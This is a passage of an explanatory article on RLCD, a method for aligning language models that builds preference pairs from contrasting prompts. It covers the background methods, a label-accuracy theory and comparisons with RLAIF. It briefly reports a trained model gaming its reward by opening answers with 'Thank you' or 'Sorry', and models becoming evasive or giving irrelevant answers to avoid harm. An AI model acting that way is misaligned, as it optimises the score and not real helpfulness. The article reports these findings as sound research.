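# RLCD: reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation for language model alignment

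## What problem was RLCD meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) is a method for training a language model to follow a principle written in plain words, such as harmlessness, without having people compare the model's answers. Kevin Yang, Dan Klein, Asli Celikyilmaz, Nanyun Peng and Yuandong Tian, of Meta AI, UC Berkeley and UCLA, described it in *RLCD: Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation for LM Alignment*. The first version, dated 24 July 2023, had "Contrast Distillation" in its title. The final version appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

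RLCD starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Such a model continues a conversation in whatever way its training text makes likely, so if a user wants help with something cruel, it may well help. By 2022 the usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLCD keeps most of the RLHF procedure and changes only where the training data come from.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

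People and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core intuition for why comparisons make good training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such comparisons to build InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. They first trained the base model to imitate example answers written by people, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, and then used the comparisons.

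To make a comparison, researchers give the model one conversation and sample two answers. The answers differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A person marks one of them as better. Conference slides by Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who complains that Joe is so annoying. In one answer, the assistant sympathises and adds that it doesn't know much about Joe. In the other, it asks why the user finds Joe annoying. The labeller chooses the question, and the two answers with their label form a preference pair.

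A training algorithm needs a number for every answer, including answers that nobody has compared. Researchers therefore assume that each answer $y$ to a conversation $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in their account of RLHF. If two answers have the hidden scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

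$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

The reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$ that estimates these scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training on $N$ preference pairs minimises the loss

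$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(a_i - b_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the score that $r_\phi$ gives to the preferred answer in pair $i$, $b_i$ its score for the other answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function. The loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead and large when it has the order wrong.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has two parts:

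$$J(\theta) = \overline{r_\phi} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this step began. The first term, $\overline{r_\phi}$, is the average score that the reward model gives to the answers of $\pi_\theta$. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the answers of $\pi_\theta$ diverge from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

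Label quality matters a great deal at this stage because a small error in the reward model's scores can become a large change in behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal solution to the objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a constant. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model wrongly scores one answer 0.3 points above another. At the optimum, the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. A real PPO run may not reach the optimum, but it pushes the model towards it.

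Good human labels are expensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. For the reward model's dataset of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so even careful human labels contain a lot of noise.

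One round of labelling is usually not enough either. Preference data work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, and the model keeps changing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic dealt with this by updating its models weekly with fresh human feedback. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, says delivery typically takes six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Academic groups could rarely afford this, and developers who changed the training goal had to collect data again.

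### Replacing the person with a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same pipeline but uses a language model to compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the judging model's chance of preferring one answer to another as a substitute for a person's. The result then depends on how closely the substitute matches human judgment and how its biases affect the model that learns from it.

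Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, partly to reduce cost and partly because their earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught the assistant to be evasive. In place of labels they wrote 16 short principles. Under one of them, the better response is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

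The process began with a supervised stage, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers and a base model then learned from the rewrites. The resulting model produced two answers to each of many harmful prompts. To label a pair, Bai and colleagues assembled one long prompt for a separate "feedback model". It contained the conversation, a principle drawn at random from the 16, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:". A few worked examples of the same task stood in front. The feedback model did not have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one:

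$$q = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}.$$

If the model gives (A) a probability of 0.3 and (B) a probability of 0.2, then the label $q$ is 0.6. The reward model learns to make $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_A) - r_\phi(x,y_B))$ match $q$, so the more confident the feedback model is, the wider the gap between the two scores. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than rounding each judgment to 0 or 1. When they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities became so extreme that they had to limit them to between 40% and 60%.

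The process still relied on people. The reward model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness as well as the 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, and the model that wrote the critiques and revisions had already gone through RLHF. The largest models in the study had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), many more than most outside researchers could train.

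AI feedback has since become common. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that it performed comparably to human feedback on summarization and dialogue, and Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data altogether. In mid-2023, however, a group with a small open model had reason to doubt whether AI feedback would work. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data worked in post-training only once GPT-4-class models arrived, and that even Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough. This is slightly overstated, since Constitutional AI came earlier, but it describes the position of anyone working with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, which Yang and colleagues set out to align.

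### Two answers that are equally bad

Yang and colleagues accept that a model's judgments are somewhat noisier than a person's. Their main complaint about RLAIF is that the two answers being judged tend to be of similar quality, because both come from the same model and the same prompt. A judge that can separate a good answer from a terrible one may be unable to choose between two mediocre ones. RLAIF relies on judging being easier than writing, and that advantage disappears when the answers hardly differ. In the slides' example about Joe, the language model scores the two replies 0.47 and 0.53.

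In a starker example from the paper, a user has asked how best to ruin someone's reputation, and the assistant has already suggested forging a document. The user now wants to claim that the person is a "\*\*\*\*" (the paper masks the word). LLaMA-7B wrote two answers. One recommends saying so in a tweet. The other begins with "No" but then recommends a more general version of the claim. Neither answer discourages the plan, and a person would struggle to pick the more harmless one. When LLaMA-7B judged the two answers, it gave the tweet a 0.422 probability of being better and the general claim 0.577.

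A reward model that fits this label exactly scores the second answer about 0.31 points higher, since $\ln(0.577/0.422) \approx 0.31$, and so learns to favour one piece of bad advice over another. Yang and colleagues describe the second answer as scoring "much higher", which seems strong for a gap of 0.155, and a value near one half is arguably the right label for a near tie. More worryingly, this gap was at the 60th percentile of all the labels that LLaMA-7B produced for RLAIF, so roughly three in five pairs received an even weaker label.

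How much harm such labels do depends on the kind of error. Random errors cancel out over enough pairs, so a larger dataset can make up for them. If the judge consistently favours something irrelevant, such as a particular word or the option that comes first, more data won't remove the error, and PPO will train the model to produce answers with that feature. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, gives a rule of thumb in its chapter summary: human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data are low in noise and high in bias. Labels from a judge as weak as LLaMA-7B could plausibly be high in both.

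Post hoc scoring, which labels a pair after both answers exist, also requires the judge to read the conversation and both answers in one prompt. Long answers therefore take more computation and need a model that can keep track of a long text, which small models in 2023 often could not do.

### Learning from a prompt without comparisons

Context distillation does not use a judge. A well-chosen prompt can make a base model behave better, and context distillation is meant to preserve that improvement when the prompt is removed.

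Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced it. They wrote a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and placed it in front of whatever the model had to answer. The model's behaviour improved, but the prompt used up space and computation every time. Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would not have had the same effect, as a toy case makes clear. Given the numbers from 1 to 63 as a prompt, a model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on those numbers has no particular reason to begin its next text with 64. So Askell and colleagues trained the model to reproduce its own prompted behaviour instead, with the loss

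$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}(p_0(X \mid C) \,||\, p_{\theta}(X)).$$

Only the original model $p_0$ receives the prompt $C$. The loss reaches zero when the new model $p_\theta$ predicts text $X$ without the prompt exactly as $p_0$ does with it.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned this into a general method. (Klein also co-wrote the RLCD paper.) A developer writes a detailed teacher prompt and a bare student prompt for the same task. The model answers the teacher prompt, then is trained to give the same final answer, without any working, when it sees only the student prompt. In one experiment, the teacher prompt held a task description with examples, and the student prompt held only the raw input. Training raised the model's score with the student prompt from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 43.4 with the teacher prompt. The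 trained model needed about an eleventh as much text at the time of use.

To apply this method to harmlessness, the developer adds a phrase such as "harmless response" just before the assistant's turn, samples an answer, deletes the phrase, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. The model now sympathizes with the user who complains about Joe and suggests that Joe may be having a bad day.

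Yang and colleagues liked that the prompt pushes the answer in a known direction, but they wanted a second answer to compare it with. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to copy every prompted answer, including the poor ones, and gives it no examples of what to avoid. Snell and colleagues note that the student generally can't outperform the teacher, at least when there is a single teacher prompt. If a 7-billion-parameter base model gives only passable answers when told to be harmless, a student that imitates them will also give passable answers at best.

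There was evidence that training on comparisons could work better than imitation. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred models trained with PPO to those that had only imitated demonstrations. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues say they stopped using context distillation before RLHF because reinforcement learning improved the model so much more. But in both cases the comparisons came from people. Reinforcement learning from a weak model's labels might easily do worse than plain imitation, because PPO would be optimizing a score that meant very little.

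Yang and colleagues therefore needed preference pairs whose labels they could trust without a human judge or a stronger model. They had the base model write the two answers under contrasting prompts, so the prompts determined the label before either answer was written.

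## How does RLCD make its preference pairs, and why might the labels be cleaner?

### From a conversation to a trained model

Besides the base model, RLCD needs conversations that stop just before the assistant's next turn. Yang and colleagues took slightly over 40,000 each for helpfulness and harmlessness from the training data of Anthropic's earlier work on those two goals. The data came with human preference labels, which RLCD doesn't use. For a third task, writing story outlines, they took 40,000 story premises from the internet.

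In one of the helpfulness conversations, for example, a user asks for the best thrillers of all time, the assistant replies with a long list of films, and the user then asks for the plot of *Gone Girl*. Every assistant turn in the transcript begins with "Assistant:", and the base model continues the text after the last colon. RLCD makes two copies of the transcript and inserts a short description, which the paper calls an affix, before the colon in every assistant turn.

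| | Earlier assistant turn (the list of films) | New assistant turn (still to be written) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt, $p_+$ | (giving an unhelpful response) | (giving a helpful response) |
| Negative prompt, $p_-$ | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |

Both prompts give the earlier turn the opposite description to the new one. Yang and colleagues did this to increase the contrast between the two answers. They don't explain why it works, but base models continue patterns in their prompts, so the earlier turn plausibly serves as a reference point. In $p_+$, the list of films is described as unhelpful, so a helpful answer should be better than that, while in $p_-$ the same list is described as helpful, so an unhelpful answer should be clearly worse.

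LLaMA-7B then writes one answer to each prompt. Given $p_+$, it described how Nick Dunne finds his home ransacked and his wife Amy missing, and comes to be suspected of killing her. Given $p_-$, it wrote, "Not sure. I forgot. Didn't it include Rosamund Pike?" RLCD labels the first answer as preferred without having a person or a model compare the two. The first answer contains mistakes, such as making Amy a novelist with the pen name Amy Adams, but the label only has to identify the better answer.

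After finishing the assistant's turn, a base model usually goes on to write the user's next line, so Yang and colleagues cut each answer off where the word "Human" appeared. If the word never appeared, they generated the answer again, up to five more times. They skipped the conversation if those attempts failed too, which was very rare.

RLAIF did badly on the same conversation, although the pair was easy. LLaMA-7B again wrote one real plot summary, and its other answer was "I don't know, what do you think it is about?" As the judge, it gave the summary only a 0.531 probability of being better. A reward model that fits this label scores the summary just 0.13 points higher. So RLAIF's labels at this scale could be weak even when a pair had an obvious winner, not only when the answers were nearly tied.

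RLCD's labels are always 1 and 0, even when the worse answer gets the 1. In another conversation, a user wanted more suggestions for nacho chips. The answer to $p_+$ was "What is your purpose?", and the answer to $p_-$ suggested nacho chips and nacho cheese chips. RLCD labels the first answer as better, and this pair counts as much in training as the one about *Gone Girl*.

The remaining steps are the usual ones from RLHF. The reward model trains on the pairs, and PPO then trains LLaMA-7B to write answers that score well. The finished model needs no affix. Yang and colleagues call the method RLCD-7B when LLaMA-7B writes the pairs and RLCD-30B when LLaMA-30B writes them, but PPO trains LLaMA-7B in both cases.

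To tune PPO for harmlessness and helpfulness, the researchers tried six KL penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.032, and between 20 and 80 PPO steps, with 512 sampled answers per step. Too many steps made the answers worse, and for story outlines this happened so early that they fixed the number of steps at 20. To choose between settings, they generated 1,000 answers with each and compared the average scores from RLCD's own reward model. This avoids relying on a stronger model, but any error the reward model has learned will also affect the choice of settings.

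### Writing the two prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for the prompts: $p_+$ should be more likely than $p_-$ to produce answers with the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. The second rule matters because the reward model is trained only on labeled pairs of texts, without a definition of helpfulness, and can learn from any regular difference between them. If $p_+$ were a long formal paragraph and $p_-$ two words of slang, the answers would probably differ in tone as well as helpfulness, and PPO might then train the language model to be formal.

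They recommend concentrating on the second rule, because even a brief description changes the answers enough to train on. For helpfulness they used one pair of affixes. For harmlessness they wrote 16 pairs to match the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, and drew one at random for each conversation. Some pairs differ by little more than a prefix, such as "(inoffensive response)" and "(offensive response)". Others differ more, such as the pair for a principle about people like Martin Luther King Jr., which contrasts "simulating a very kind person" with "simulating a really evil person". Several also mention helpfulness, as some of the original principles do.

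In the conversation about ruining someone's reputation, ordinary sampling had produced two pieces of bad advice, but these affixes produced a pair whose label is clearly right. With a positive affix, LLaMA-7B called the plan a bad idea, said the claim was probably false, and warned that even a true one could have serious consequences for the person's life. With a negative affix, it began "By all means, please do" and added that the internet never forgets.

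For story outlines, the contrast is in the opening words of the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote three pairs of openings, aimed at how interesting the outline is, how well formed it is and how closely it follows the premise. Every opening ends with "1.", so the model starts a numbered list right away. Since this makes the answers similar in form, they worried less about matching the words before the "1.".

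The second rule doesn't prevent every shortcut. In preliminary experiments, the trained model quickly learned to start most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts because they thought the comparison with RLAIF would be fairer without these openings, though they acknowledge that the openings do make an answer trivially more harmless.

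A matched pair such as "polite" and "impolite" would satisfy both rules and could still cause this problem. Polite answers contain more thanks and apologies, so the reward model learns to reward those words. PPO training then adds them, because that raises the reward more easily than improving the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues had to notice this pattern themselves and rewrite the prompts, so although RLCD needs no human labels, it still benefits from a person reading the results.

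When they replaced the 16 pairs with four that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics and offence, the trained model often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, since an irrelevant answer is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful.

Yang and colleagues also ran RLAIF with both answers written under $p_+$ to check whether the positive affix alone was responsible for RLCD's results. The resulting model did no better against RLCD than ordinary RLAIF did. They conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters, rather than the wording of $p_+$. The test rules out the affix alone as an explanation, but this variant differs from RLCD in both the answers and the source of the labels, so the test can't show how much each contributes.

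### A simple model of label accuracy

An appendix to the paper uses a small mathematical model to explain why RLCD's labels might be more accurate. In this model, each answer $o$ has a true quality $A(o)$ on the attribute of interest. The quality of answers to a prompt $p$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu(p)$ and variance 1. The judge's estimate of each answer's quality includes a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge prefers the answer with the higher estimate. Yang and colleagues set the two variances equal for simplicity, noting that the same LLaMA model writes and judges the answers.

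In RLAIF both answers come from the same prompt, so the true gap $D = A(o_1) - A(o_2)$ has mean 0 and variance 2. The judge sees $D + E$, where $E$ is the difference between its two errors and also has variance 2. Its label is right when $D$ and $D + E$ have the same sign. The correlation between them is $2/\sqrt{2 \times 4} = 1/\sqrt{2}$, and two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$ share a sign with probability $1/2 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. This gives

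$$P(\text{RLAIF label correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(1/\sqrt{2})}{\pi} = 0.75.$$

RLCD has no judge, and its accuracy depends on how far apart the prompts push the answers. Let $\Delta = \mu(p_+) - \mu(p_-)$. The true gap $A(o_+) - A(o_-)$ now has mean $\Delta$ and variance 2, and the label is right whenever the gap is positive:

$$P(\text{RLCD label correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

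where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the prompts make no difference, $\Delta$ is 0 and the labels are coin flips. At $\Delta = 3$ about 98% are correct. Solving for the point where the two methods are equal shows that RLCD needs a $\Delta$ of about 0.95 to match this judge.

Labels are more accurate when the answers are further apart, as expected, but RLCD can also label hard pairs more accurately. The paper defines these as pairs whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of 100 million trials, the judge labels only 52.8% of hard pairs correctly, while RLCD with $\Delta = 3$ labels 57.4% correctly.

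A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose the two answers differ in quality by $d$. The judge picks the better one with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is 0.528 at a typical gap of 0.1. RLCD's label is right if the answer to $p_+$ is ahead by $d$ and wrong if it is behind by $d$. Under the normal distribution above, the first case is $e^{d\Delta}$ times as likely as the second, so

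$$P(\text{RLCD label correct} \mid \text{gap } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\Delta}}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 3$, this is 0.574, so knowing which prompt produced each answer helps identify the better one even when the two are almost equally good. By the same calculation, RLCD labels the hardest pairs more accurately than the judge once $\Delta$ exceeds about 1.13.

A very large $\Delta$ would give almost perfect labels but poor training data, because a reward model learns little from pairs in which one answer is obviously terrible. Yang and colleagues therefore aim for a moderate $\Delta$. They also suggest weaker prompts for larger models, whose answers probably vary less in quality, although they used the same prompts for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B.

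### How accurate were the labels in practice?

Yang and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model, which they trained on the human preference pairs that came with the Anthropic conversations. Label accuracy here means the share of pairs on which the label agrees with this model. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the $\Delta$ that would produce RLCD's measured accuracy under the formula above.

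| Task and model that wrote the pairs | RLAIF label accuracy | RLCD label accuracy | Implied $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-7B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-30B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness, LLaMA-30B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

RLCD's labels are more accurate in all four rows, by 8 to 14 percentage points. But the implied values of $\Delta$ are far below the 3 in the paper's example, and even below the 0.95 that RLCD would need to match the judge in the theory. RLCD's labels are still more accurate because the real judge is much worse than the theoretical one. To reproduce RLAIF's helpfulness accuracies in the model, the standard deviation of the judge's errors would have to be about 5.2 for LLaMA-7B and 1.8 for LLaMA-30B, instead of 1. Yang and colleagues suspected that the judge's errors might be larger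 than assumed at small scales, because the judge has to read both answers at once.

RLCD's advantage on hard pairs nearly disappears when $\Delta$ is 0.66 or 0.91. It would label about 52% of them correctly, compared with between 50% and 52% for judges this noisy. If the theory is roughly right, almost all of RLCD's gain in accuracy comes from pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

The harmlessness results for RLAIF don't fit the theory. A judge with symmetric errors, however large, would still be right at least half the time, so accuracies of 0.44 and 0.46 suggest a judge that tends to prefer the answer the separate reward model considers worse. A position bias wouldn't explain this, because the order of two answers from the same prompt is arbitrary, so the bias would only pull accuracy towards 0.5. LLaMA-7B may well have had such a bias, as it favoured the second answer in all five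 randomly chosen harmlessness examples in the paper.

Yang and colleagues suggest two better explanations when they discuss reward models trained on these labels. A small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Some of the judging instructions also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

RLCD's own harmlessness labels were not much better than chance with LLaMA-7B, and one example shows how a negative prompt can fail to produce the more harmful answer. When a user wanted to vandalise a mailbox, LLaMA-30B answered the negative prompt by scolding the user for "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". This wording closely matches one of the negative affixes, so the model may have applied the description to the user's request instead of its own answer. In its answer to the positive prompt, which RLCD labelled as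 more harmless, the model said that there were lots of ways it could help but that it couldn't give specific advice.

All of these figures depend on the separate reward model, which is imperfect. Yang and colleagues point out that the people who labelled its training data may have followed different instructions from those in the RLCD and RLAIF prompts. The reward model can also make ordinary mistakes. If, for illustration, it were right about 75% of pairs and its errors were unrelated to the labels, a measured accuracy of 0.68 would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.86, and $\Delta$ would be about 1.5 instead of 0.66. The same correction would lower the accuracy of RLAIF's harmlessness labels, which is already below 0.5 at 0.44.

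Accurate labels also don't guarantee that the reward model learns to measure quality. In the theory, the answers to $p_+$ and $p_-$ differ only in quality, so a reward model that measured quality perfectly would predict the labels as often as they are correct. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on RLCD's helpfulness pairs and found that it predicted 80% of the labels on unseen pairs, which is higher than either helpfulness accuracy in the table. The separate reward model used for the table may have underestimated the labels' accuracy, but the new model may also have learned to recognise the prompts' other effects on the text, such as answer length, which correlated with the new model's scores.

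## How did RLCD compare with RLAIF and context distillation?

Yang and colleagues compared the answers of models trained with RLCD, RLAIF and context distillation. For each task, they trained LLaMA-7B with each method on the same set of about 40,000 conversations or story premises. They then trained LLaMA-7B again, using LLaMA-30B to write the training answers and, for RLAIF, to judge them. They also compared the trained models with untrained LLaMA-7B.

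### The competing methods

The context distillation model learned to imitate only answers generated with RLCD's positive prompts. RLCD also uses answers to negative prompts as bad examples, and it adds reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had not released the code or models behind *Constitutional AI*, so Yang and colleagues built their own version of RLAIF with AlpacaFarm, an open-source toolkit for experiments on learning from feedback. They used Anthropic's judging instructions for harmlessness but left out the worked examples, because RLCD's prompts have none either. It also had no supervised stage of critique and revision, and no human comparisons for helpfulness. In effect, their version is the RLCD pipeline with a different way of making preference pairs, so the comparison tests the pairs but doesn't show how RLCD would fare against Constitutional AI as Anthropic ran it.

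The smaller judge, LLaMA-7B, was also at a known disadvantage. Yang and colleagues read Anthropic's results as showing that an AI judge needs both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to label harmlessness better than chance. LLaMA-7B was smaller than that and was given no worked examples. RLAIF was therefore very unlikely to do well on harmlessness, though the comparison is still relevant to researchers who can only run a small model.

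The paper's stated limitations include English-only experiments, the small size of the trained model, every method's dependence on its prompts, and the lack of tests with other algorithms such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How people and GPT-4 judged the answers

For each comparison between two methods, workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI rated 200 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). For harmlessness, they were instructed to go with their first reaction. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings so that a higher score is better and the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes a tie 4.5 each.

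GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose one answer from each of 1,000 pairs per match-up. If it refused to choose or had no preference, each method got half a point. The order of the two answers was random for both kinds of judge.

The table gives RLCD's average human score and the percentage of comparisons it won with GPT-4.

| RLCD against | Model that wrote the training answers | Harmlessness, people | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
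|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | LLaMA-7B | 5.62 | 84.8% | 5.88 | 85.4% |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-7B | 4.51 | 69.7% | 5.73 | 89.5% |
| RLAIF | LLaMA-30B | 4.71 | 60.3% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| Context distillation | LLaMA-30B | 4.80 | 64.5% | 5.72 | 74.9% |

The paper gives no error margins for these results, but rough ones can be estimated. If two methods were tied, GPT-4's percentage would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. The range for the human scores depends on how much the ratings vary. If the ratings were spread evenly over the eight points, the range would be about 4.2 to 4.8.

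When LLaMA-7B generated the preference pairs, RLCD clearly beat RLAIF. It also beat context distillation on helpfulness, where people scored it 5.73 to 3.27. On harmlessness, people rated RLCD and context distillation about equally (4.51 to 4.49), but GPT-4 preferred RLCD in about 70% of comparisons. Both results can be right if RLCD won often by small margins and lost less often by larger ones. The GPT-4 evaluation also used five times as many examples.

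With LLaMA-30B's pairs, RLCD still scores well above context distillation on helpfulness, but its lead over RLAIF nearly disappears. None of the human scores against RLAIF is clearly different from a tie. GPT-4 still prefers RLCD on harmlessness, and its slight preference for RLAIF on helpfulness (52.2%) is within the margin of error.

The same change was larger for story outlines. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF in 78.5% of comparisons when the pairs were generated by LLaMA-7B, but in 35.9% when they were generated by LLaMA-30B. The human score fell from 5.97 to 4.76. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues describe RLCD as "still equal or better at 30B scale". That fits the human ratings, but GPT-4 clearly preferred RLAIF's outlines at that scale.

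Yang and colleagues also measured helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts, since a model could become harmless by refusing to answer anything. RLCD did at least as well as RLAIF and context distillation on this measure. Its human scores against them ranged from 4.50 to 4.88, and GPT-4 preferred it in 55% to 71% of comparisons.

One of the paper's examples shows why RLCD did so well on helpfulness at the smaller scale. A user asks what Thomas Edison invented. The context distillation model answers "The light bulb", and the RLAIF model says that Edison "was an American inventor and businessman". RLCD-7B writes a full paragraph about the phonograph, the light bulb and other inventions. Its answer is the most informative, although it wrongly credits Edison with inventing the video camera.

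Raters working from first impressions could easily miss such mistakes. In another example, a user asks how to get to the Gershwin Theatre in New York. The RLAIF model trained on LLaMA-30B's pairs gives the correct address, 222 West 51st Street, while RLCD-30B directs the user to West 45th Street.

### Why the lead shrank

RLAIF should improve at 30B because a larger judge labels pairs more accurately. Its average helpfulness score, measured by the separate reward model from the label check, rose from 0.06 to 0.91. But RLCD's score fell from 0.98 to 0.80, even though its labels had become more accurate.

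The comparisons with untrained LLaMA-7B show the same pattern, and here the baseline was the same at both scales. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred RLCD-7B's answers in 90.7% of comparisons and RLCD-30B's in 81.3%. On outlines, GPT-4's preference rate fell from 76.0% to 55.7%, and the human score fell from 6.02 to 5.03. On harmlessness, GPT-4's rate fell slightly, from 82.8% to 78.9%, while the human score rose slightly, from 5.44 to 5.59.

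RLCD therefore gained little or nothing from using a model four times as large to write its pairs. The paper doesn't explain why. Yang and colleagues left the prompts unchanged, which may have made the larger model's answers in each pair so different that the reward model learned little from them. Or the reward model may have been less reliable during PPO because it was trained on LLaMA-30B's answers, which differ from anything LLaMA-7B would write, and then had to score LLaMA-7B's. But the second explanation would also apply to RLAIF, which still improved on helpfulness.

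People and GPT-4 picked the same answer 60% to 80% of the time in most comparisons. For RLCD against RLAIF at 30B, they agreed on only 62.8% of helpfulness answers and 59.0% of outlines. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be a less reliable judge when both answers are good.

These percentages are hard to compare because chance agreement is higher when one method wins most of the time. Two judges who each preferred RLCD in 85% of cases would agree 74.5% of the time even if their choices on individual examples were unrelated. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF about that often for harmlessness at 7B, and the measured agreement was 76.1%. In a near tie, unrelated choices would match only half the time, so 62.8% may reflect at least as much real agreement about individual answers.

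### Did the reward models agree with people?

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, on 2,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled pairs for these tasks. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. It includes a version of RLAIF, tried only for harmlessness, whose judge saw Anthropic's worked examples.

| Method | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
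|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 35.6% | 45.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% |
| RLAIF with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% | not tested | not tested |
| RLCD | 52.4% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

RLCD beat ordinary RLAIF in every column, though by only half a point on helpfulness at 30B. Oddly, RLAIF's 7B reward model was right only 35.6% of the time on harmlessness, so reversing its choices would have made it much more accurate than RLCD's. Worked examples helped, but they raised RLAIF's accuracy above chance only with the larger judge, as Anthropic's results had suggested.

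A reward model's agreement with human harmlessness labels was a poor guide to how harmless the finished model would be. At 7B, RLCD's reward model agreed with the labels barely more often than chance, yet GPT-4 preferred the model trained with it to untrained LLaMA-7B in 82.8% of comparisons. At 30B, RLAIF also produced fairly harmless answers, although its reward model disagreed with the labels more often than not. Yang and colleagues point out that the labels may contain errors or biases. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies. The test pairs also came from Anthropic's models, and a reward model may rank those poorly while still pushing LLaMA-7B in a useful direction.

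The reward models also differed in confidence, probably because RLCD's labels are binary. On helpfulness at 7B, RLAIF's reward model assigned an average probability of 0.508 to the answer that people preferred, while RLCD's assigned 0.601.

### Which part of RLCD made the difference?

RLCD differs from RLAIF in its prompts, its answers, and the source and strength of its labels. Yang and colleagues tested several 7B variants that change only some of these. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD to each variant and, for reference, to ordinary RLAIF.

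| RLCD-7B against | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
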